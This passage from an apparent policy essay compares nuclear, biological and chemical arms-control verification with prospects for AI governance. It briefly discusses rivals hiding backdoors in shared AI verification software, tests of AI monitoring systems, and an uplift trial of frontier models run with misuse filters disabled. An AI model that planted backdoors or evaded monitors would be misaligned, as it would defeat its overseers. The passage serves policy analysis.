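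They proposed instead that an international authority should own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving harmless research and industry to individual countries. This makes a breach much easier to recognise. Under a simple ban on bombs, inspectors have to work out what a country intends to do with its uranium. If only the authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine breaks the rule, whatever their stated reason, and inspectors have warning long before a bomb is built.

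The plan depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also be turned into an explosive, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of both occur only in special geological conditions, and neither had much commercial use in 1946. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could be extracted from clay or iron.

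### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. He announced the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and discussing afterwards how to verify the ban. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side seemed inclined to change its position over the next six months.

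Each proposal put more of the early risk on the other side. Under the American plan, other countries would open their mines and plants while the United States could keep making bombs until a later stage, not yet decided. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would give up its bombs before anyone had agreed on inspections, at a time when it was sending its soldiers home and feared Soviet troops in Europe. The American plan also carried some early risk for the United States. Acheson's committee estimated that the facts needed for the negotiations alone could save a well-equipped country as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme.

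Soviet documents show some movement on inspection, at least on paper. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Soviet scientific adviser complained in October 1946 that his delegation seemed to oppose any verification. The next month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and some forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. At the end of December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals were never adopted because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council.

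Baruch's manner did not help. TIME's *Atomic Age* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked American inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil still backed his demand for an immediate showdown. But a more tactful envoy would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge the failure "overdetermined" because the two powers distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. The Soviet government was worried about an American monopoly on bombs that worked as intended, and no one rejected the plan for fear that countries would be unable to control their own bombs.

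### Counting kilograms

Governments later settled for much less. President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology under international rules in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency check their nuclear material. They may still own reactors and enrichment plants, an arrangement the consultants had thought hopeless in 1946.

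The agency compares the material a country says it has with what inspectors can measure, rather than trying to judge the country's intentions. Its unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It aims to detect a loss within a set time, based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
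|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Critics say these amounts are too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the US government has since said that 4 kg could be enough for a bomb.

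At each plant, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A plant's plutonium accounts rarely balance exactly, because nobody can perfectly measure plutonium dissolved in tanks and pipes. If the measurement errors have a standard deviation of *σ*, a theft must be at least about 3.3*σ* to be detected 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. At a plant with a *σ* of 2 kg, that is 6.6 kg, which is less than one significant quantity.

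Theft is much harder to detect at very large plants. A plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the planned size of Japan's Rokkasho plant, would handle around 8,000 kg of plutonium. If *σ* is 1% of that, or 80 kg, the smallest theft that inspectors could reliably detect from a yearly balance is 264 kg, enough for 33 bombs by the agency's measure. A monthly balance reduces this to 22 kg, which is still enough for nearly three bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and continuous measurements.

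Fissile material is a usable chokepoint because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without it, and making it takes specialised plants. Inspectors can weigh it, detect its radiation, and find traces of it on a cloth wiped across a wall. Inspections are also easier to accept because nuclear plants are isolated from the rest of the economy. Advances in technology could erode these advantages. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* asks whether a company with a commercial process for enriching uranium with lasers could keep the details secret for decades, and whether a profitable plant would inspire other countries to develop their own.

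The system's best-known failures support part of the 1946 argument. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium, partly at a site where they had regularly checked declared material. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as too inefficient. The inspectors had missed the secret work because it was not in the accounts they checked. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

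North Korea is a different kind of failure, because inspectors found evidence of undeclared activity but other governments failed to find a response that worked. In 1992, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors took samples that suggested the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, fourteen years after the agency's warning.

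Still, most countries with nuclear power have not built weapons, so the consultants were too pessimistic about what inspection could do without international ownership. But their fear that rivalry would overwhelm inspectors has not been fully tested, because the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states do not have to put all their material under safeguards, and the IAEA mostly checks other countries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of research that draws on nuclear history, reports one explanation for why the NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed, which is that by the 1960s both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and both gained from keeping other countries out. China joined the IAEA in 1984 and the NPT in 1992, nearly three decades after its first nuclear test.

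### Telling blasts from earthquakes

By the mid-1950s radioactive fallout had made nuclear tests unpopular, and a test ban looked easier to check than disarmament. In the summer of 1958 scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva to decide whether instruments could detect a secret test. They considered pressure waves in the air, sound in the sea, radio pulses, radioactive debris and ground tremors. In August they agreed that some 170 land stations and ten ships, with occasional flights and inspections of suspicious sites, could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

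Small underground tests were the hardest to monitor because they could be mistaken for earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every station first moves upward. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the first movement is up at some stations and down at others. When the signal is weak, this first movement disappears in the background noise. The experts thought that between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a deep five-kiloton explosion.

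The experts who proposed the Geneva network had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957. When the United States set off more underground explosions in October 1958, the signals were weaker than the experts had expected. Earthquakes are roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude, so an error of 0.3 in the expected magnitude doubles the number that could be mistaken for a bomb. In 1959 an American panel concluded that the network would perform at 20 kilotons only as well as the experts had said it would at five, although better instruments could recover much of the lost capability.

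The physicist Albert Latter then showed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In theory, the signal could shrink 300-fold, and in a 1966 experiment in a Mississippi salt deposit it shrank about 70-fold. A country would have to dig an enormous hole and dispose of the rock secretly, but the idea gave opponents of a ban a lasting argument. Soviet delegates suspected that the Americans were looking for reasons not to sign and at first refused to discuss the new data.

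The dispute then narrowed to the number of inspections. By early 1963 the Kennedy administration would accept seven visits a year to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. Khrushchev offered three and saw anything more as a licence to spy, an example of the transparency-security trade-off. Suppose there are 70 suspicious tremors in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. They would have a 42% chance of finding at least one test with seven visits and a 20% chance with three. Inspectors with seismic data would do better than chance, but neither number would have guaranteed detection. Since both might have deterred a government that feared exposure, the remaining disagreement was largely political.

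The treaty signed in Moscow in August 1963 bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It has no inspectors because each side could monitor the three banned environments with its own instruments. The limits of detection explain why the governments left out underground tests, but only partly explain why they were content to keep allowing them. Weapons designers on both sides wanted to keep testing, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff made an active underground programme a condition of their support. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

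Better instruments did not lead to a wider test ban, which suggests that detection was not the main obstacle. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, many times larger than the smallest explosions that seismologists could already detect. The United States delayed ratification and in the 1980s accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. They disagreed partly because the same explosion sends a stronger signal through the hard rock of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than through the rock of Nevada, so American estimates of the size of Soviet tests tended to be too high.

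Scientists had to get near the sites to settle such questions. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts a visit by Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to China's test site at Lop Nur around 1980. Agnew, whom Hecker calls the first Westerner to go there, took rock cores home so that his former colleagues could study how the ground carried seismic waves. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped negotiators agree on new inspection rules, and the 1974 treaty entered into force in 1990, sixteen years after the two governments had accepted its limit.

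A full ban followed in 1996, with a monitoring network of 321 stations planned around the world. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, after opponents argued that small tests might escape detection and that the United States might need to test its own ageing weapons. In 2006 the unfinished network detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than one kiloton. The difficulty of detecting small underground tests was a real constraint in 1963, but it is now a much weaker reason for refusing a ban. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the treaty has never entered into force.

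### Locks on one's own weapons

In 1960 members of Congress and Agnew, then a scientist at Los Alamos, toured NATO bases in Europe and saw allied aircraft standing ready with American nuclear bombs, sometimes guarded by a single young American soldier. Engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, responded with the permissive action link, a switch that keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses.

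A permissive action link is a form of control of use, because it prevents a thief, an ally or a rogue officer from firing a working weapon. Other devices, which keep a bomb from detonating in a fire or a plane crash, are closer to control of behaviour. Neither kind of control was close to complete when the superpowers began signing treaties. American submarine missiles had no permissive action links throughout the Cold War. In January 1968, less than six months before the NPT opened for signature, an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over the ice.

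Governments therefore signed arms treaties without waiting for the locks. The test ban came a year after Kennedy's order, when most American weapons still lacked locks, and it limited explosions that governments set off deliberately. Because their control was imperfect, the superpowers signed an agreement on nuclear accidents in 1971. It committed each of them to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and to warn the other of an accident that might lead to war.

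The locks may still have helped international agreement. The NPT forbids nuclear powers to hand control of their weapons to others, and NATO's arrangements were easier to defend if allied pilots could not use American bombs without an American code. The nuclear case is also weak evidence about severe failures of control, because even without locks the superpowers had guards, launch procedures and weapons that did not act on their own. We don't know whether they would have signed treaties if their weapons had sometimes launched without orders.

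### Sharing the locks with rivals

A country has a selfish reason to make its rival's weapons safer, since an accident could start a war that involves both. Yet the United States has shared nuclear safety methods with some rivals and refused them to others. Ding (2024, *Keep your enemies safer*) used archives and interviews to compare four of these decisions.

Between 1961 and 1963 the United States shared basic nuclear safety and security methods with the Soviet Union, including the idea of the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons. In December 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's top lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech. Soviet engineers could build their own version from the idea alone, without learning anything important about American warheads.

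By the 1990s the devices were much more complex and had become part of the warhead's inner workings. Teaching another country to build them meant passing on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers find hard to write down, and risked revealing how the weapons worked. Ding finds that the United States shared complex methods with Russia between 1994 and 2007, when scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories were working closely together, but withheld them from China between 1990 and 1999 and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003. Ding concludes that hostile states can share simple methods, but that sharing complex ones requires enough technical cooperation for scientists to trust each other with sensitive subjects.

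The Soviet case supports this well, because relations were extremely poor. The other three are harder to interpret, since scientific trust and political goodwill often rise and fall together. Washington was on better terms with Moscow in the 1990s than it had been for decades. With Pakistan, American officials also had to consider their obligations under the NPT, which does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear power. American and Chinese weapons scientists began exchanges in 1994, but these collapsed in 1999 amid accusations of Chinese espionage. Four decisions by one government are too few to fully separate the effect of a technology's complexity from the effect of politics.

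Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, argues that US cooperation with China was worth the risk. He says it helped China build a modern nuclear regulator and become a responsible nuclear power. He thinks Americans who attribute China's weapons mainly to theft underestimate Chinese scientists. Hecker took part in some of this history, so he is not a neutral judge. The contacts he describes have become rare. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, says competition between the two countries has derailed official work on nuclear security. Experts from both sides still met near Beijing in July 2026, without the backing of official talks (NTI, 2026).

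### What carries over to AI

Safety methods for AI raise a similar problem, because some of them also make AI more useful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This can make the model both safer and more capable. The paper assesses four areas by asking whether a joint project would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help one rival catch up, expose secrets, or give somebody a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

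| Area | What rivals would work on | Main danger | How hard to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm claims about AI systems or data centres | Inspectors might learn about hardware and security, or a rival might hide a way to fake compliance | Easier |
| Protocols | Written safety procedures and common rules for reporting incidents | A government might shape the rules to favour its own companies | Easier |
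| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software for safety research | Others could use the same tools to build stronger or harmful AI | Harder |
| Evaluations | Tests of what AI systems can do | Methods for getting the best performance out of a model also improve it, and tests of weapons knowledge might reveal secrets | Harder |

The ranking is a matter of judgement, and some work fits more than one category. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could safely develop tests for the systems that monitor an AI, even though such systems count as infrastructure. They also suggest publishing the code of verification tools and paying people to find flaws, which would make hidden backdoors more likely to be found. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It uses the history of the locks to argue that Washington may want to make Chinese AI safer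 but might be wiser to avoid technical matters and discuss incident reporting and risk management.

The four areas do not include training methods for controlling an AI system's behaviour. These methods are probably closer to the complex locks of the 1990s than to the simple ones of 1962, because developers build them into the model. A government could explain the general idea to a rival with little risk, but practical help with a particular system might reveal how that system was built. If states had to solve control of behaviour everywhere before they could agree on anything, they would have to start by sharing some of the knowledge that is hardest for rivals to share. Verification research is easier to share and more directly useful for a treaty.

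Researchers disagree about how much the rest of nuclear history can teach. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use it to draw lessons for AI. She notes that critics often object to proposals for an "IAEA for AI" because software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies do most AI development, and governments do not agree on the dangers as they did after Hiroshima. Many of the works focus instead on AI chips as a physical chokepoint. But chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation, and model weights can leak in a way that uranium cannot. Hatz also reports a more hopeful analysis by Mauricio Baker, who thinks verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods early.

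Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even where it breaks down, because it gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry, warnings from failed plans, and examples of bold proposals that governments once took seriously. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project as a reason to doubt that a leading AI developer could keep its ideas secret long enough to finish its safety work at the last moment. Hatz's conclusion may partly reflect how she chose the works. She included only those that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so writers who thought the comparison useless were unlikely to appear.

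Zaidi and Dafoe add that a lasting treaty may be harder to achieve for AI than for nuclear weapons. Once a country can retaliate after a surprise attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, so it gives up little by accepting a limit. By contrast, they see no obvious point at which more powerful AI would stop being worth having. They also expect accidents to be harder to manage with AI than with bombs or reactors, because bombs and reactors do not learn or adapt.

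## Biological and chemical weapons: one treaty without inspectors, one with them

Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Both times they had to leave a large and useful civilian industry in place, even though a factory that makes medicines or pesticides has much of what a weapon-maker needs. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an agency in The Hague with about 500 staff, inspects factories and has confirmed that member states destroyed every chemical weapon they declared.

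### A ban that depends on purpose

Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not a tonne of it. Because the article does not list forbidden microbes or machines, it also covers organisms that nobody had imagined at the time, including any that an AI system might design. Its weakness is that outsiders have to judge what the owner intends.

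Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promised to destroy their stocks within nine months after it took effect in 1975, but nobody was assigned to check. A government that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

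Governments accepted such loose terms partly because biological weapons seemed dispensable. President Nixon had renounced them in November 1969 without asking for anything in return, warning of their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". A disease can spread back to the army that released it. Poor control of the weapon's behaviour was therefore a reason to give it up, the opposite of what the precondition claim implies. The example is limited because the United States still had nuclear weapons as a deterrent, the kind of ready substitute that Emery-Xu and colleagues stress.

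### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three custodians, and it expanded its weapons work after signing. From about 1973, much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. In 1992, after President Yeltsin had acknowledged a military cause, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was able to interview families and map the victims. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the plant, and farm animals had died further along the same line. The leak was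 accidental, but it came from a programme that deliberately violated the treaty, and better control of the spores would have made that violation harder to detect.

The lack of inspections also fed Soviet suspicion. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he toured their sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. In 1992 Britain, Russia and the United States agreed to open sites to each other, but Russian visitors to a Pfizer plant in Indiana, which the US Army had built for germ weapons during the Second World War, came away suspecting that it still had a military use. The visits gradually stopped, and none reached the Russian army's laboratories.

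### The protocol of 2001

Inspections in Iraq gave mixed evidence about whether inspectors could find a biological programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far stronger powers than any treaty would allow, yet Iraq did not admit to an offensive programme until 1995. The most useful clue was that Iraq had imported some 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have needed.

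Members of the biological treaty began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995 and had a draft of about 200 pages by the spring of 2001. It would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities and created an agency to visit some of them at random and investigate suspected breaches. The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would expose defensive research and companies' secrets without catching cheats or reassuring anyone, and that the protocol would weaken export controls. Washington saw a transparency-security trade-off in which any visits limited enough to protect its secrets would be too weak to verify compliance.

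Many American allies thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that, to study the threat, American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small plant that could have produced germs. The government said this was legal because its purpose was defensive. The ban depends on purpose, so other countries had to take the government's word for that.

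### Lists, declarations and inspections

The chemical treaty also defines what it bans by purpose. Under its "general-purpose criterion", any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and amounts that fit that purpose. Chlorine purifies drinking water, but it is a chemical weapon when a helicopter drops it on a town. The negotiators added three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to give inspectors something more definite to check, and chlorine is on none of them.

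| Group | Examples | Main rule for members |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard agent | Each state may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and of mustard agent | Plants must declare amounts above thresholds that run from 1 kg to 1 tonne a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which industry uses in bulk | Plants must declare more than 30 tonnes a year |
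| Most other organic chemicals | Solvents, plastics ingredients | Plants must declare more than 200 tonnes a year |

Routine inspection teams visit declared plants to confirm that they make what their owners declared and nothing from Schedule 1. The teams can test samples with instruments set to report only listed chemicals, so they do not learn a company's recipes. American and Soviet engineers had used the same idea in the sensor that checked missiles leaving a factory.

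Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can also demand a search of any site in another member's territory, known as a challenge inspection. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the search only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. But the state can cover equipment, negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter, and keep them off the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. No member has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. A government that made an accusation and found nothing would look foolish, and it might have to reveal its intelligence sources.

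Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States almost 28,000, together 94% of the total. Russia finished destroying its stock in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the last deadline the treaty allowed. No earlier treaty had eliminated so much of a class of weapon under international inspection, but the total includes only what governments chose to declare.

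### Syria and other violations

Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013, under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and handed them over for destruction, but its declaration was incomplete. A joint team from the OPCW and the United Nations found the government responsible for another sarin attack, at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. OPCW members voted in 2018 to let the agency name culprits itself, and its investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including a chlorine attack at Douma that killed 43 people.

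The inspectors were good at establishing what had happened but could not make anyone act on it, much as with North Korea's plutonium. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors back in, and the agency said more than 100 other sites might have been involved in the programme, beyond the roughly 26 that Assad's government had declared.

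Inspections can also miss weapons that a country has not declared. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denies it. The general-purpose criterion already banned Novichoks as weapons, but they were not on any schedule until members added them to Schedule 1 in 2019. The United States has also accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine.

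### What made the difference

Distinguishability explains much of why only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Both kinds of weapon are hard to tell from civilian products, but only biology has enough different uses to fall in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some experts now think true verification of the biological treaty may be impossible, because the same equipment and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon.

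Chemical weapons are also easier to detect because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent, so inspectors can look for large stocks and the ingredients used to make them. A biological stock can be regrown from a tiny sample. If a bacterium divides every half hour and never runs out of food or room, one cell weighing a trillionth of a gram becomes about 280 grams in a day. A state can therefore destroy all but a vial of its stock before a visit and grow more afterwards, which makes the accounting methods that the IAEA applies to plutonium of little use for microbes.

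Trade secrets only partly explain why the biological treaty has no inspectors. Chemical firms have secrets too, but they helped test the inspection rules and lobbied for the chemical treaty. They wanted to distance themselves from poison gas, and American firms stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out, because members restrict trade in listed chemicals with non-members. Drug companies depended more on secret strains and processes, and the biological protocol offered them little in return for accepting inspections.

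Political interest explains much of the timing. Moscow rejected foreign inspectors in 1972 and accepted them in the late 1980s, when Iraq's gas attacks had also made the danger vivid. But the same political thaw did not produce a biological protocol in the 1990s, so politics cannot be the whole explanation either. Most likely, biology made inspections both more intrusive and less conclusive, so a government with drug companies and defensive research to protect saw little reason to accept them. Because the two treaties differ in all these respects at once, comparing them cannot show how much each factor contributed.

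### What the biological treaty achieved without inspectors

Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. In *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings for two decades, credits the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) with a major part in this. Almost every country has joined, and no government now claims a right to have germ weapons. A state that wants them has to hide its factories, tests and training, which costs money and makes defectors dangerous to it.

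It is difficult to say how much of this restraint the treaty caused. The United States decided to destroy its stocks before the treaty existed, and most generals would probably have avoided weapons that act slowly and can infect their own people anyway. The treaty did not stop determined violators. The Soviet Union ran a secret programme while it was a member, and so did South Africa in the 1980s. About half the members submit the annual reports on laboratories and outbreaks that they promised to exchange, and the treaty's permanent office has about four staff.

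### The American proposal to verify with AI

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise after 24 years of American opposition to verification. Fluegel reported that Russia called the idea "brilliant", and thought the political opening mattered more than the technical idea.

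The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by the disarmament scholar Jean Pascal Zanders, reports that the proposal came without a design. The US government published no background paper and submitted nothing to the negotiators who met in Geneva that December. At a lunchtime event on 15 December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested using AI to help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification at the end, without connecting it to AI. When an audience member asked how anyone would make sure that such a system worked and keep people's confidence in it, the speakers avoided the question.

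Control of AI behaviour would matter most to this treaty in answering that question. Governments would have to believe that the system was accurate and that its American makers had not biased it. Even a good system would leave most of the work to people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it examined 10,000 laboratories, five of which were secretly making weapons, and flagged 90% of the guilty ones and 1% of the innocent ones. It would flag four or five guilty laboratories and about 100 innocent ones, so about one flag in 23 would be correct. Somebody would then have to visit the flagged sites, and the treaty gives nobody the power to do so.

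By August 2026 the proposal had shrunk further. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a US-German event that month on using AI to carry out the treaty, both in the near term and later, once models and data improve. The event's description does not mention verification. In the negotiations, according to CBW Events, the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

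Those negotiations aim to strengthen the whole treaty and must end by consensus. By late August, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of their draft report, but the part on verification would only create another group to discuss the subject. The last five days of talks begin on 7 December 2026, and members will review the result in 2027. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". States also still disagree over exports. Some want easier access to biological materials and know-how, while others want to keep the right to refuse it, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Biggest gap in bioweapons governance is 'international situation'* reports that the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, attributed the main difficulty to the "international situation"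 and polarised national positions.

### Does AI help people do the laboratory work?

The Soviet programme needed thousands of trained people. If AI could replace some of their skill, more governments and small groups could attempt such work, and the treaty would have to restrain many more people. By early 2025 one of OpenAI's models beat 94% of expert virologists on written questions about problems in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The test did not measure whether a beginner could use the answers in a laboratory.

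Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks, with safety training but no teaching. The tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence and used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The companies' misuse filters were off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without control of use.

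| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| What the researchers had assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Succeeded at growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily have been due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also got further through almost every step the researchers tracked. In a post hoc analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

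So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, adds that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not ask anyone to join the steps into one project, so it is weak evidence about whether a beginner could make a weapon. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* reports that SecureBio and RAND later reread the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice. This makes the result less reassuring, because newer models can correct wrong advice but not a beginner's poor lab skills.

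The models have improved since. Developers publish a "system card" with each new model, describing its abilities and risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses one threshold for real help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. It treats Claude Opus 5 as past the lower threshold but not the higher. Anthropic writes that the same judgement was much less clear for the stronger Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and that without its safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic is assessing its own products, but it has little commercial reason to exaggerate this danger. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on the next version, Mythos 5.1, and noted that the tests for novel weapons depended heavily on human experts, which makes them slow to repeat for every new model.

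The Stanford biologist Drew Endy, however, thinks today's chatbots have a fairly limited effect on the overall risk, according to Enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's reporting. He is more concerned about models trained directly on genetic data. Researchers have already used AI to design viruses that do not exist in nature, though these infect bacteria and not people, according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026).

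The Biological Weapons Convention obliges each government to prevent biological weapons within its own territory, and a government's ability to do so now depends partly on how well AI companies control the use of their systems. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for a separate agreement on AI and biological weapons as disconnected from reality. Article I already bans biological weapons whatever tools are used to make them, but states lack a way to verify compliance. CFG's *Double-edged tech* questions whether bodies such as the OPCW have the expertise to judge what a general-purpose AI system can do.

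AI companies that watch for misuse face the same difficulty as an inspector in a vaccine factory. According to Vesti.bg's *Новата опасност*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked requests about making microbes more infectious and about bird flu variants that could spread more easily among mammals, and acknowledged that the research could serve medical as well as military ends. Some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories. Refusals may stop an individual with few resources, but a government can build its own model or train its own scientists. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which summarises RAND's research, concludes that controls on access may not work against states and that others will have to deter them instead.

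## Open-weight models: capabilities that cannot be recalled

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious accounts and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. It loses most of that power when it publishes the model's weights, because people can then run and modify copies on machines the company has no access to.

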